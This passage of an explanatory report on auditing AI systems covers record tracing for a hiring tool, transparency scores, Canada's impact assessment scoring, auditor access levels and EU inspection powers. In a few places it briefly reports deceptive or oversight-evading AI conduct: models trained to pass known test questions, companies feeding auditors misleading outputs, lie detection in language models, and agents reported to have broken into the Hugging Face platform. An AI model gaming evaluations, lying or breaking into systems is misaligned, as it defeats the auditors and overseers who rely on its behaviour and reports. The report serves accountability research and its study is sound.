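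Developers provide the full documentation to authorities on request. Companies that build on a model are entitled only to a shorter set of information about its abilities, limits and technical requirements. The provider of the ranking tool may therefore be unable to show its own auditor how the AI company trained or tested the model.

### Tracing one claim through the records

Suppose an auditor is checking the hotel chain against the 80% rule for shortlisting rates.

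The auditor begins with the provider's technical documentation, which states that version 4.2 of the tool meets the 80% rule for men and women. It cites a test report that an engineer signed on 12 December. The engineer ran the tool on 3,000 old applications for ten vacancies, half from men and half from women. The tool shortlisted 104 men and 96 women, so the women's rate was 92% of the men's.

The report also records that the engineer tested version 4.2, which consisted of prompt 17 and the language model's 3 November release. It identifies the test data by a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file's contents that would almost certainly change if the file were altered. The auditor recalculates the code from the provider's stored copy and gets the same result.

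The auditor then checks whether the rankings in the chain's logs for the year carry the same version, prompt and model release as the test report. If a ranking doesn't, the report is evidence about a different system from the one that ranked those applicants.

Over the whole year, the women's shortlisting rate was 74% of the men's. Because the logs record the model release, the auditor can split the year in two. In each half, 3,000 men and 3,000 women applied.

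| Period | Model release in the logs | Men shortlisted | Women shortlisted | Women's rate as a share of men's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January to June | 3 November | 210 | 190 | 90% |
| July to December | 20 June | 250 | 150 | 60% |
| Whole year | Both | 460 | 340 | 74% |

The tool met the 80% rule before the new model was introduced and failed it afterwards. The provider has no test report for the 20 June release, so the auditor has also found that the provider broke the rule requiring it to test each new version.

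AI companies often let customers request a model by a general name that always leads to the current release. If the provider had used such a name and the logs did not record the release, the same name would appear in them all year. The tool would still be version 4.2, because the provider itself had changed nothing. The auditor would have a test result of 92% and a real-world result of 74% for what looked like one product. The auditor could not tell whether the test was poor, the applicants had changed or the model had changed. A monthly chart would show a drop in July, but the chain might also have started hiring seasonal staff that month. The auditor could still record that the chain's shortlists broke the 80% rule, but nobody could say with confidence what needed fixing.

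### How complete are the records?

Outsiders cannot see most companies' internal files, so researchers measure what companies publish. The broadest measurement, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public sources with help from an AI agent. Two people independently scored every indicator and agreed 89% of the time. Companies could then respond with corrections or new information, which raised scores by almost ten points on average.

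The average final score was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The results varied sharply by subject:

- On the properties of training data, such as size and languages, companies earned 15% of the available points on average.
- Twelve companies published tests of their models' abilities, but only two released the code and prompts needed to repeat them.
- Four companies tested for risks before release and published the results with the model.
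- No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test data. Without that information, a reader cannot tell whether a model solved a problem or had already seen the answer.
- Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for basic information about the model, such as its size and architecture. Many of them publish model cards or technical reports that leave it out.

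All 13 companies published a change log, but at least six, including Amazon and Meta, disclosed no protocol for numbering and retiring versions. Businesses that build on those companies' models may struggle to confirm which model version they are using, and the second version of the trace lacks this information.

The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 in 2024, but the fall exaggerates the decline in transparency because the researchers replaced 55 of the indicators and kept only nine unchanged. Some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Participation also fell, with 30% of the companies contacted agreeing to submit reports, down from 74% (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, project website, 2025).

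A company with a low score may still keep good records privately. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) describes voluntary commitments and new laws as increasingly focused on private disclosure. An auditor with access to private files might still work well, but the public would have less information with which to check the auditor.

Smaller developers' documentation also has gaps. In *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI* (2024), Weixin Liang and colleagues examined cards on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Developers most often filled in the section on training and most often left out those on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation. An auditor would particularly need the last two.

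### Paperwork written for the auditor

More complete records would not necessarily mean better-run systems. Verma and colleagues quote the accounting scholar Michael Power, who called auditing "an active process of making things auditable". An organisation that expects an audit may put its effort into producing documents that an auditor can check, whether or not the work behind them improves. The hotel chain could add a box labelled "I have read this application" for recruiters to tick. A recruiter could tick 280 boxes in a few minutes without reading the applications, and the records would still show full compliance with the rule on human review.

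The draft European standard gives this worry some support, since it requires providers to write their quality management documentation "for an audience of auditors". Developers also often regard documentation as slow and optional, according to Verma and colleagues. Those who do are likely to leave it until an audit is approaching.

Records made during the work are harder to fake later than a policy document, which only has to be consistent with itself and can be written the week before the audit. To fake the trace above, the provider would need a test report, a version history and a stored data file that agreed with one another. These would also have to match logs on the hotel chain's computers and billing records at the AI company, neither of which the provider controls.

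Genuine records can still mislead if a provider keeps only the favourable ones. For example, it might run its fairness test five times on different samples and file only the best result. A dated plan that sets the sample and the pass mark before the first run makes this harder, as does logging every run automatically.

The objection is therefore strongest against policies, risk files and tick-boxes, and weakest against logs and version histories that several parties hold. An auditor with only a few days would probably learn more by picking ten rankings from the logs and tracing them back to the technical documentation than by reading the documentation from the start.

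## How does an impact assessment work, and what can an auditor check in it?

An impact assessment is a forecast that the organisation responsible for a system makes before the system goes live, whereas technical documentation, logs and test reports describe what a system is or what it has done. A year later, an auditor can check parts of the forecast against dates, documents and results.

Impact assessment comes from environmental law. Under the National Environmental Policy Act, in force since 1970, US federal agencies must set out the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. The US Supreme Court held in 1989 that the Act prohibits only uninformed decisions, so an agency that has properly studied the damage may still go ahead, even if the decision is unwise. Governments adapted the method to personal data in the 1990s. Since 2018 the EU's General Data Protection Regulation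 has required a data protection impact assessment wherever handling personal data is likely to put people at high risk. Also in 2018, the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, proposed a version for algorithms in public agencies.

### The steps of an assessment

Assessors start by describing the system and how it is used. For the hotel chain, they would need to record that busy recruiters rarely reach the bottom of the ranked list of applicants. This fact is easy to leave out, but it probably matters most, because the ranking can determine whose applications recruiters read even if they don't have to follow it.

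Next they list the people affected. These include applicants, but also people who never apply because the online form does not work with their screen reader. This second group will be missing from the tool's data.

For each possible harm, the assessors estimate severity and likelihood. Severity usually depends on how badly each person would suffer, how many people would suffer, and whether anyone could undo the damage. A qualified applicant ranked 150th loses one interview, but if every large hotel in the city uses the same tool, that applicant may lose an interview at each of them and never learn why. Test results can support an estimate of likelihood, though for a new system the assessors may have little beyond opinion.

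They then choose a measure for each serious harm, name the person who will carry it out and set a date. The chain might have recruiters read 20 applications picked at random from outside each shortlist. A senior manager decides whether to go ahead, change the plan or drop it, and signs the decision. The chain publishes the assessment if a law or its own policy requires that, and reviews it when the tool, its use or the pool of applicants changes.

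### Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment

Canada turns these steps into a score using the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, an online questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, last updated on 28 May 2026. The Secretariat sets management rules for the federal government, and its directive on automated decisions requires federal departments to complete the questionnaire. According to the Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers systems that make or support decisions about someone's rights, privileges or interests. It therefore covers a tool that only ranks applicants for a recruiter.

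The directive does not apply to private employers like the hotel chain, so this example assumes that a Canadian federal department buys the ranking tool to fill clerical jobs. The scores in the fourth column are invented, but the maximums come from the current questionnaire.

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum | Ranking tool | Main reasons for the score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Project | 10 | 22 | 9 | The public watches AI in hiring closely |
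| System | 9 | 17 | 9 | An outside company built and configured it |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 10 | It is a trade secret and hard to explain |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 1 | It concerns employment |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 30 | Losing a job offer can affect income for months |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 33 | CVs are personal, unstructured text |
| Raw impact score | 65 | 169 | 92 | |

The department scores its mitigation measures separately, out of 77. Consultations can earn up to 10 points, and measures on data quality, fair procedure and privacy up to 67. If the mitigation score is at least 80% of the maximum (62 points or more), the department takes 15% off the raw impact score. Otherwise, the raw score doesn't change. The result, as a percentage of 169, determines the impact level. Level I (hardly any impact) covers results up to 25%, Level II (moderate) up to 50%, Level III (high) up to 75%, and Level IV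 (very high) anything above that.

Suppose the department's first draft earns 59 mitigation points. The current score stays at 92 out of 169, or 54%, which is Level III. The project team then writes two procedures, one for logging every change to the tool and one for logging each time a recruiter overrules it. These raise the mitigation score to 62, which lowers the current score to 78, or 46%. The tool is now at Level II, although the way it ranks people hasn't changed.

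The deduction is all or nothing, and it changes the level only of systems that score a little above a boundary. It can bring a system down from Level III if the raw score is below about 59%, and from Level II if it is below about 30%. It can never lower a system by two levels. There is a reasonable case for rewarding departments that take precautions, but the 80% threshold gives a team just short of it a strong incentive to find one more question it can answer "yes" to.

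Scores also fall because the Secretariat tells teams to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer. This is cautious for mitigation questions, since the team gets no credit, but for risk questions it means that an unknown answer counts as low risk.

#### The duties at each level

The level determines what the department must do. These are the main duties in the 2023 text of the Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*:

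| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert review, with at least a summary published | None | One expert | One expert | Two experts |
| Analysis of effects by gender and other characteristics | None | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notice to the people affected | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and a published description of the system | As Level III |
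| Explanation | General, published | Individual, with each refusal | As Level II | As Level II |
| Final decision | System may decide | System may decide | A human | A human |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Recurring courses, with proof of completion |
| Plan for system failure | None | None | Yes | Yes |
| Special approval | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

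If the department writes a procedure for recording when humans overrule the tool, the tool could drop from Level III to Level II, and the department would no longer be required to have a human make the final decision.

The Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed requiring notice and training at every level, and approval by an assistant deputy minister at Levels I and II. It kept the requirement that a human make the final decision at Levels III and IV. The Secretariat has since revised the directive, so an auditor should take the exact duties from the text in force.

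#### Review and publication

A department completes the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch, to confirm that the answers match the system it built. It publishes the final results in English and French on the government's open-data portal. It must then review, approve and update the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functionality or scope changes.

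The department chooses its own review schedule. The Secretariat suggests more frequent reviews for systems that affect many people, operate in fast-changing conditions or fall in Level III or IV, but sets no minimum frequency. An auditor can therefore fault a department for missing its own review date, but will find it harder to fault one for choosing a distant date. It is also unclear whether a supplier's new language model changes a tool's "functionality" if the tool does the same job as before.

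### One point from a higher level

Much can depend on a few answers in an impact assessment. One example is the assessment of Knockri, commercial software that transcribes and scores candidates' recorded interview responses. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat planned to pilot it with about 350 candidates for administrative and executive jobs, and its own human resources staff did the assessment. The Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* reports a raw impact score of 33 and a mitigation score of 37.

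The maximum scores were lower then, at 126 for risk and 46 for mitigation, according to an earlier version of the Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. Knockri's raw score of 33 was 26% of the maximum, which is Level II. Its 37 mitigation points were just above the 80% threshold of 36.8, so it qualified for the deduction. That reduced its current score to 28, or 22%, which is Level I.

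At least two of the 37 points are doubtful. The team claimed one for having undertaken a privacy impact assessment, but gave April 2024 as the estimated completion date. The Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal* lists 28 February 2024 as the release date of the results. Perhaps the team read "undertaken" as "begun". It claimed another point for removing identifying details from personal information, but under "method" described only a plan to delete the information after five years. Without either point, the mitigation score would have been 36 and the tool would have been in Level II, which requires an expert review, a notice to candidates and an analysis of effects by gender.

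Some of the risk answers are odd too. The team answered "no" to whether the system would use personal information as input, although the input was recordings of candidates talking about their work, and the Secretariat's *Privacy Impact Assessment Summary for Using Artificial Intelligence to Automate Candidate Evaluations* covers the same software. The team also answered "no" to whether the system would make assessments that need judgement or discretion. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* records a "yes" to that question, worth four points, for an assistant that helps staff look up pay rules. Scoring an interview seems to need at least as much judgement.

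The pilot was not necessarily dangerous. The Secretariat planned for a human resources adviser to review every candidate, and candidates could choose an in-person assessment instead. But the Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* requires expert review only from Level II upwards, so a team that wrongly scores its system below that level also avoids the review that might have caught the error.

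An auditor can also check how the assessment weights different risks. Knockri got four risk points for connecting to other IT systems and one for being about employment. Its effects on rights, dignity, health, income and the environment got one point each, the minimum, for a total of five.

#### How many systems have an assessment?

In 2024 Joanna Redden and colleagues at Western University in Ontario published a register of about 300 automated tools in Canadian government. The federal portal held fewer than two dozen assessments at the time. The directive does not cover systems that predate April 2020 or that play no part in decisions about individuals, so the gap does not measure how many departments broke the rules. Outsiders had no easy way to tell which of the tools without an assessment should have had one.

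Officials and outside experts had already raised the problem. The Secretariat's *Phase 1 of Stakeholder Engagement on the 3rd Review of the DADM* summarizes consultations on the directive in which participants asked for a public register of automated decision systems, stronger oversight, and better assessments that were easier to find. The draft *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* lists periodic review, peer review and the timing of publication among the challenges.

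After Knockri's assessment, the Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) added questions on whether the training data represent the people affected, whether some variables stand in for protected characteristics such as race, and what happens to people the system wrongly overlooks. These questions improve the assessment but make old and new scores hard to compare. An auditor who finds that a system has moved from Level I to Level II should first check whether the system changed or only the questionnaire did.

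### Assessments in the EU, the US and international guidance

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires a fundamental-rights impact assessment from some deployers of high-risk systems. After the 2026 postponement, the duty starts on 2 December 2027. It applies to public bodies, to private organisations that provide public services, and to any deployer that uses AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A city council that used the ranking tool would need an assessment, but the hotel chain, which uses the same tool on its applicants, would not.

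The deployer must describe how, for how long and how often it will use the system, who is likely to be affected, the specific risks to those people, how humans will oversee the system, and what it will do if those risks occur, including how people can complain. It must complete the assessment before first use, notify the market surveillance authority of the results, and update anything that goes out of date. Article 27 sets no score and no level of risk at which the deployer must stop. It also lets a deployer rely on an earlier assessment of a similar case, including one by the provider, which saves work. However, a provider who has never seen the council's recruitment office may describe human oversight that does not exist there.

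The US federal requirement is in memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. Tools for screening federal job applicants are presumed to qualify. This test is narrower than Canada's, which also covers systems that only support a decision. Before using a high-impact system, an agency must document its purpose and expected benefit, the quality of the data, the potential impacts, the costs and a schedule for reassessment. Someone in the agency who did not help to develop the system must review it, and an official must formally accept the remaining risk, so an auditor can start with that official. An agency's chief AI officer can waive the requirements in writing for a particular system.

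ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, is one of two voluntary impact assessment methods produced by international bodies. It gives guidance on when to assess, whom to involve, how to record foreseeable benefits and harms, and who should approve the result. Nobody can certify an organisation against it, because it contains recommendations rather than requirements. Organisations have a practical reason to use it because ISO/IEC 42001, the certifiable standard for managing AI, requires impact assessments.

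The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, adopted its HUDERIA method for impact assessments in November 2024. Assessors first analyse the context to decide whether a system needs closer study. They then consult affected people, rate each risk to human rights, democracy or the rule of law, and write a plan to reduce it. They rate the scale of the harm, the number of people it reaches, its reversibility and its probability. HUDERIA keeps these four ratings separate, whereas in Canada's score a low mark for one factor can cancel a high mark for another.

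### What an auditor can check

An auditor can check much of an assessment against the facts. The date of the final version and the first live ranking in the logs show whether the department finished in time. The auditor can also check that the assessors answered every question, covered every group the rules list, added up the score correctly and published the right version. The Secretariat's *Complete the review checklist*, written for its expert reviewers, includes checking whether the documents support the answers and whether any discrepancy points to a different impact level. An auditor can check both, and doing so for Knockri would have been enough to find the doubtful points.

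The auditor can also check the measures listed in the assessment, though this takes more effort. If recruiters are supposed to read 20 random applications from outside each shortlist, the auditor can pick ten vacancies and look for the 200 reviews. If the measures include an appeal process, the auditor can look at what happened to the last few appeals. An assessment that lists measures this specific is far more useful than one that lists "appropriate human oversight".

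An auditor can also question whether the assessors foresaw the right harms. The Knockri team expected little to no effect on candidates' economic interests, reasoning that the number of job openings stays the same whatever the selection method and that many candidates already have jobs. Both points may be true, but neither addresses the harm to a candidate whom the software wrongly marks down. An auditor can report that the reasoning is thin, but can't determine from records how much weight a lost job offer should have.

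Auditors can test some of these judgements once the system has been in use for a while. If the department had predicted that women would reach the shortlist at no less than 80% of the men's rate, a year of logs showing 74% would prove the prediction wrong. An auditor could then ask whether the department noticed and what it did. A prediction of "moderate impact" can hardly ever be proved wrong in this way. Auditors therefore have reason to press for numbers at the first audit, even rough ones, so that they can test them at the second.

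### Who decides what counts as an impact?

An auditor who checks an assessment line by line still works from the assessor's list of harms. This is the central criticism that Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and colleagues make in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (2021). They distinguish harms, which people suffer, from impacts, which institutions agree to measure and answer for. The two can differ greatly. For example, an employer can calculate a gap in shortlisting rates as an impact, but its logs won't show the harm to someone who gets discouraged and stops applying after 40 automatic rejections.

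Andrew Selbst reached a related conclusion in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021) by looking at how companies respond to regulation. A company that has to interpret a vague duty tends to do so in ways that limit its liability and disrupt its business as little as possible. Selbst still favours requiring assessments because, even if they don't change a company's plans, they leave documents that regulators can use to learn how companies make these decisions and to write better rules. His argument seems right for assessments that reach a regulator or the public, but much weaker for those that stay in a company's files.

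One reply is to let the people affected help draw up the list. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, designed such a process in 2022 for developers seeking medical images from the National Health Service. The developers would write their own assessment, discuss it with patients and members of the public, and then revise it before a committee decided whether to give them access to the data. For the ranking tool, a similar panel might include people who had been turned down for hotel jobs. They would be more likely than a software engineer to mention that seasonal workers have gaps in their CVs every winter.

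Mona Sloane and colleagues described in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020) how an organisation can consult people for show and keep all the power to decide. Under Canada's scoring, a department can even earn the full deduction without consulting anyone, because measures other than consultation are worth 67 of the 77 mitigation points. The Knockri team consulted academics and international organisations, but did not list job candidates or their representatives.

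An auditor can do more than count meetings if the organisation keeps a list of every concern that participants raised and its response to each. The auditor can then check a sample of these against the final design and see which concerns the organisation rejected and why. This makes it harder for the organisation to consult people and then ignore what they say, though it doesn't show that the right people were consulted.

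## What information can an auditor demand, and how is it kept confidential?

Whether an organisation must hand over its records and impact assessments depends on who is asking. A private auditor usually gets the access agreed in its contract with the organisation. Notified bodies, national authorities and the European Commission have legal powers to demand more, and they must keep what they learn confidential.

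### What each depth of access can show

Software testers classify access by how much of a system's inner workings they can see. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and study the outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gave to each possible answer. White-box access covers everything inside the model, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training), and lets the auditor retrain it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers the training data, code, internal test results and other information about how a developer built the system.

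| Access | What an auditor can learn | What remains unknown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Published documents | What the company claims about its system | Which unfavourable results it left out |
| Queries to the system | How this version responds to the auditor's inputs | How it responds to inputs nobody tried, and why |
| Logs and internal documents | What the system did and who knew of problems | Anything nobody wrote down |
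| Staff interviews | How people actually work, including unwritten habits | Whether the accounts are true, unless other evidence supports them |
| Training data | Whom the data cover, and any harmful or unlawful content | How the finished model behaves |
| Code and training procedure | What the developer optimised the system for | How the finished model behaves |
| Weights | Hidden abilities and weaknesses that queries may miss | Why the developer made its choices, and how customers use the system |

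Some developers publish their models' weights, including the developers of Llama 4, Qwen and DeepSeek, according to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026). If the provider had built the ranking tool on one of these models, the tool's auditor could examine the language model without asking anyone's permission.

#### Why queries may not be enough

Casper and colleagues object to black-box audits mainly because an auditor can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. As in red-teaming, finding no failure does not rule one out. A company that knows the test questions can also train its model to answer them well without fixing the underlying fault.

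An auditor who can only query a system also cannot test its parts separately. Suppose the provider strips names from CVs before the language model reads them. An auditor who submits the same CV under a man's name and a woman's name will get identical scores, even if the model itself would favour the man's name. The tool passes the test because of a filter the auditor does not know about, and it may still mark down an applicant who mentions a women's football team.

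An auditor who has the model's weights can calculate which small changes to an input would push the output towards a failure, instead of guessing. The auditor can also retrain the model briefly on a few harmful examples, which sometimes brings back abilities that the developer had suppressed but not removed. Casper and colleagues also describe a chatbot that may flatter its users' politics. If a simple classifier could not tell conservative users from liberal ones from the model's internal activity, that would be stronger evidence of equal treatment than sample conversations. They acknowledge that such methods are still imperfect.

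#### Why queries are the minimum

In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) argue that every auditor needs at least black-box access, because only the trained model shows how a system behaves. The same data or training procedure can produce very different models, so an auditor who sees only the data or the code can find warning signs but can seldom reach a conclusion.

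Reading a system's objective can give an auditor useful warning signs. Around 2017, Facebook's news feed began ranking posts with emoji reactions weighted five times as heavily as "likes". The company's data scientists later found that posts attracting angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An auditor who had read the ranking objective early on could have asked Facebook to justify that weighting, but might never have learned of it from querying the feed alone.

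Black-box tests are particularly useful for periodic audits because an auditor can run the same test every year even if the provider has replaced the model, as long as the tool still takes applications and returns scores. Cen and Alur accept that some audits need more access, for example to establish what a developer intended, but they think full access is often unnecessary.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested how much extra access helps auditors. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied each network's size, amount of data and level of access to the model being audited. The value of access depended heavily on the task.

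To measure fairness, the networks estimated the gap between two groups' average predictions in 1,650 small classifiers. More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smallest networks, while access to the classifiers' internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap depends only on the classifiers' outputs.

The networks also had to detect a cheating company that answered some queries with the model's response to a different input. Networks that saw only the model's final predictions did no better than guessing, however many queries they made. Detection improved as networks saw more of the model's internals, which are harder to fake consistently.

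In the third task, the networks had to detect lies told by four large language models. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they averaged 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no access to the models' internals. They averaged 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and one internal layer, and 0.98 with that layer and all 3,000 transcripts. But on kinds of lie they had not trained on, networks with full access and the most data averaged 0.67.

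The classifiers had only five inputs each, so the exact figures will not carry over to a hiring tool, though the pattern probably will. An auditor checking the 80% rule would do better to ask for more applications than for the weights, but would need other evidence that the provider had answered honestly, which the hotel chain's own logs could provide.

### The incentive to hand over less

The information an auditee volunteers depends partly on who bears the burden of proof. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a statistical test, where a system *f* complies with a requirement if *g*(*f*) ≤ 0. For the 80% rule, *g* would be 0.8 minus the ratio of the women's shortlisting rate to the men's. An auditor who presumes compliance needs strong evidence that *g*(*f*) is above zero before reporting a failure.

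From July to December, the ranking tool shortlisted women at 60% of the men's rate. Suppose the hotel chain gives the auditor all six months of logs, covering 6,000 applications. If the true rate for women were 80% of the men's, chance would produce a gap that wide less than 1% of the time. If the chain instead hands over only one month, in which the tool shortlisted 42 of 500 men and 25 of 500 women, the ratio is still about 60%, but chance would produce such a result more than 10% of the time. An auditor using the common 5% threshold could not then reject the presumption of compliance, so the chain would gain by withholding the other five months.

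If the auditor instead presumed non-compliance, the chain would have to show that its ratio was at least 80%, and a chain that complied would want to supply as many logs as possible. New York City's hiring rules require enough data to make an audit "statistically significant" but do not specify which presumption applies. Cen and Alur argue that employers have a reason to release as little data as they can if auditors presume compliance.

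### Legal powers in the EU

#### Notified bodies

Annex VII of the AI Act, in the European Commission's text, sets the order in which a notified body can obtain information about a system:

1. **Documentation and data.** The notified body examines the technical documentation. Where relevant and necessary for its task, it gets full access to the training, validation and testing data, if appropriate through a remote connection.
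2. **Further evidence and tests.** It can require the provider to supply more evidence or carry out more tests. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must run adequate tests itself.
3. **The trained model.** It can obtain access to the model, including the relevant parameters, only on a reasoned request, after it has exhausted all other reasonable means and found them insufficient. EU law on intellectual property and trade secrets still applies.

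The provider must also let the notified body into the premises where it designs, develops and tests its systems.

This order seems to contradict Cen and Alur, who would give every auditor access to the trained model from the start. But a notified body can hardly run its own tests without sending inputs to the system, so the strict conditions may apply only to access to the model's internals, which would make the conflict smaller. Annex VII does not make this explicit, however, and a provider could argue that the conditions cover queries too.

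#### National authorities

The provider of the ranking tool assesses its own compliance, so no notified body will use these powers on it, but national authorities can still investigate. Article 21 requires a provider to give an authority, on reasoned request, all the information needed to demonstrate compliance and any logs the provider controls. This duty starts on the same dates as the other high-risk rules and does not cover logs that only the hotel chain holds.

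The European Commission's *Article 74* gives market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that police products on sale, full access to the documentation and data sets they need for their work. They can obtain source code only if it is necessary to assess compliance and checks based on the data and documentation have failed or proved insufficient. The article does not mention weights, which affect a language model's behaviour far more than its code does, so whether authorities can demand them is open to dispute.

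An authority investigating the ranking tool might need information that belongs to the company that supplies its language model. Under the European Commission's *Article 75*, an authority that has made every appropriate effort to get such information can ask the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, for help. The Office can enforce access and must pass on whatever it considers relevant within 30 days. The provider's own auditor has no equivalent right.

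#### The Commission and general-purpose models

The Commission has broader powers over general-purpose models. *Article 91* (European Commission) lets it demand the documentation that developers must keep and any further information it needs to assess compliance. *Article 92* (European Commission) lets the AI Office evaluate a model if that information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks from the most capable models. The Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its tests and safeguards. The power to evaluate models has applied since 2 August 2026, according to *Article 92* (artificialintelligenceact.eu).

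*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission ask for access to a model's source code, its weights and the computers that host it, and for the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. The Commission can ask for everything the developer's own employees can see. It can also make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing, which makes it harder for the developer to learn the tests and prepare for them.

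If the Commission appoints outside experts, it checks their information security and any contracts they had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object to an expert by giving reasons. The regulation took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

### What happens when an auditee refuses

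According to *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a developer of a general-purpose model can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentionally or negligently withholding requested documents or access, or for supplying misleading information.

For other AI systems, the maximum fine for giving misleading or incomplete information to a notified body or national authority is €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, according to Sorena's compliance guide *EU AI Act Enforcement*. For small companies, the lower of the two applies. A notified body cannot fine anyone, but it can refuse a certificate, so a provider that withholds essential evidence may be unable to sell its system.

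The 2026 amendment gave the AI Office stronger powers over the systems it supervises directly, mainly systems that companies build on their own models and those within very large online platforms. These powers include on-site inspections and periodic penalty payments, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*.

Private auditors can demand information only under their contract or a law that obliges the auditee to cooperate. The Digital Services Act, for instance, requires large platforms to give their auditors access to all relevant data and premises and to answer their questions. If the auditee still refuses, the auditor's main sanction is what it writes in the report.

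Accountants have rules for this in International Standard on Auditing 705, which covers audits of financial statements. An auditor whose client restricts the work first asks management to lift the restriction. If management refuses, the auditor tells the client's board and looks for the evidence elsewhere. If that fails, the outcome depends on how much the missing evidence could matter:

- If the possible effects are material but confined to one part of the accounts, the auditor gives a **qualified opinion**, which approves the accounts "except for" that part.
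- If the effects could be both material and pervasive, the auditor withdraws where the law allows, or issues a **disclaimer of opinion**, a statement that the auditor could not reach an opinion.

If the hotel chain supplied its logs but did not let the auditor interview recruiters or watch them work, the auditor could still report on shortlisting rates and version testing, but would have to qualify the conclusion because the auditor could not confirm that recruiters read applications before rejecting them. If the chain also withheld the logs, the auditor would probably have to disclaim an opinion.

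Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to draw "adverse inferences" when a company refuses access without adequate justification. They cite ISA 705 as a precedent, but that standard is milder. Under it, an auditor who lacks evidence reports the gap, and gives an adverse opinion only when the evidence shows that the accounts are seriously wrong. Adverse inferences would discourage refusals more strongly, but they would sometimes condemn a company that had a good reason to refuse, so the independent arbitration that Brundage and colleagues also propose would be essential.

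Readers can more easily overlook limits on an auditor's access that were agreed in advance than a refusal to give access. For example, Goyal and colleagues point out that when the evaluator METR investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into the Hugging Face platform, it could not query the main model involved. Casper and colleagues want every audit report to state what access the auditor had, because readers otherwise cannot tell how far to trust an audit that found no problems.

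### Why companies resist

Companies have good reasons to limit access. Cen and Alur call the training procedure arguably the most valuable intellectual property behind a commercial AI product. Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without its safeguards. Training data and logs may contain personal details, such as the CVs of thousands of applicants for hotel jobs who never agreed to let an auditor read them. Brundage and colleagues add that export controls may bar some foreign nationals from seeing certain information, and that an auditor who works for several AI companies could carry ideas from one to another.

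According to Goyal and colleagues, outsiders with only black-box access have used ordinary queries to work out a model's characteristics, extract its training data and train cheaper imitations. However, companies that sell access to a model already accept these risks from their customers.

Casper and colleagues reply that developers already trust their employees with the same secrets. Competitors regularly try to recruit those employees, who may therefore be a greater risk than auditors bound by confidentiality agreements and professional rules. This argument is convincing for weights, which a company can keep on its own computers, but less so for training methods, because an auditor will still remember a technique when visiting the next client. Casper and colleagues themselves doubt whether companies could, without help from the law, give visiting auditors as strong an incentive to follow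 the rules as employees have.

In 2021, Google told the EU that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. The fairness results from Goyal and colleagues give this claim some support, but in their manipulation test, the company could have cheated an auditor who saw only its answers.

### Ways to protect confidential information

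#### Reading rooms and remote access

An auditor can study secret material in a secure room at the company, on the company's computers, without taking a copy away. This weakens the evidence very little, because the auditor can still see everything and run any test that full access allows. Other industries, including nuclear power, have long used on-site inspection. The drawbacks are the cost of travel and the company's control of the room, which may let its staff see what the auditor is testing.

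Remote access can hide the weights while still letting an auditor run tests that depend on them. The auditor sends an instruction, the company's computers carry it out, and only the result comes back. Companies have sold simple versions of this. OpenAI, for example, let customers retrain GPT-3.5 without seeing its weights. Broader access is harder to design, because an auditor who requests the right combination of internal values may be able to reconstruct the weights. Casper and colleagues also describe a proposal to give auditors a mock model and mock data, so that they can develop tests for the company to run on the real model and data.

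#### Restricted teams and redaction

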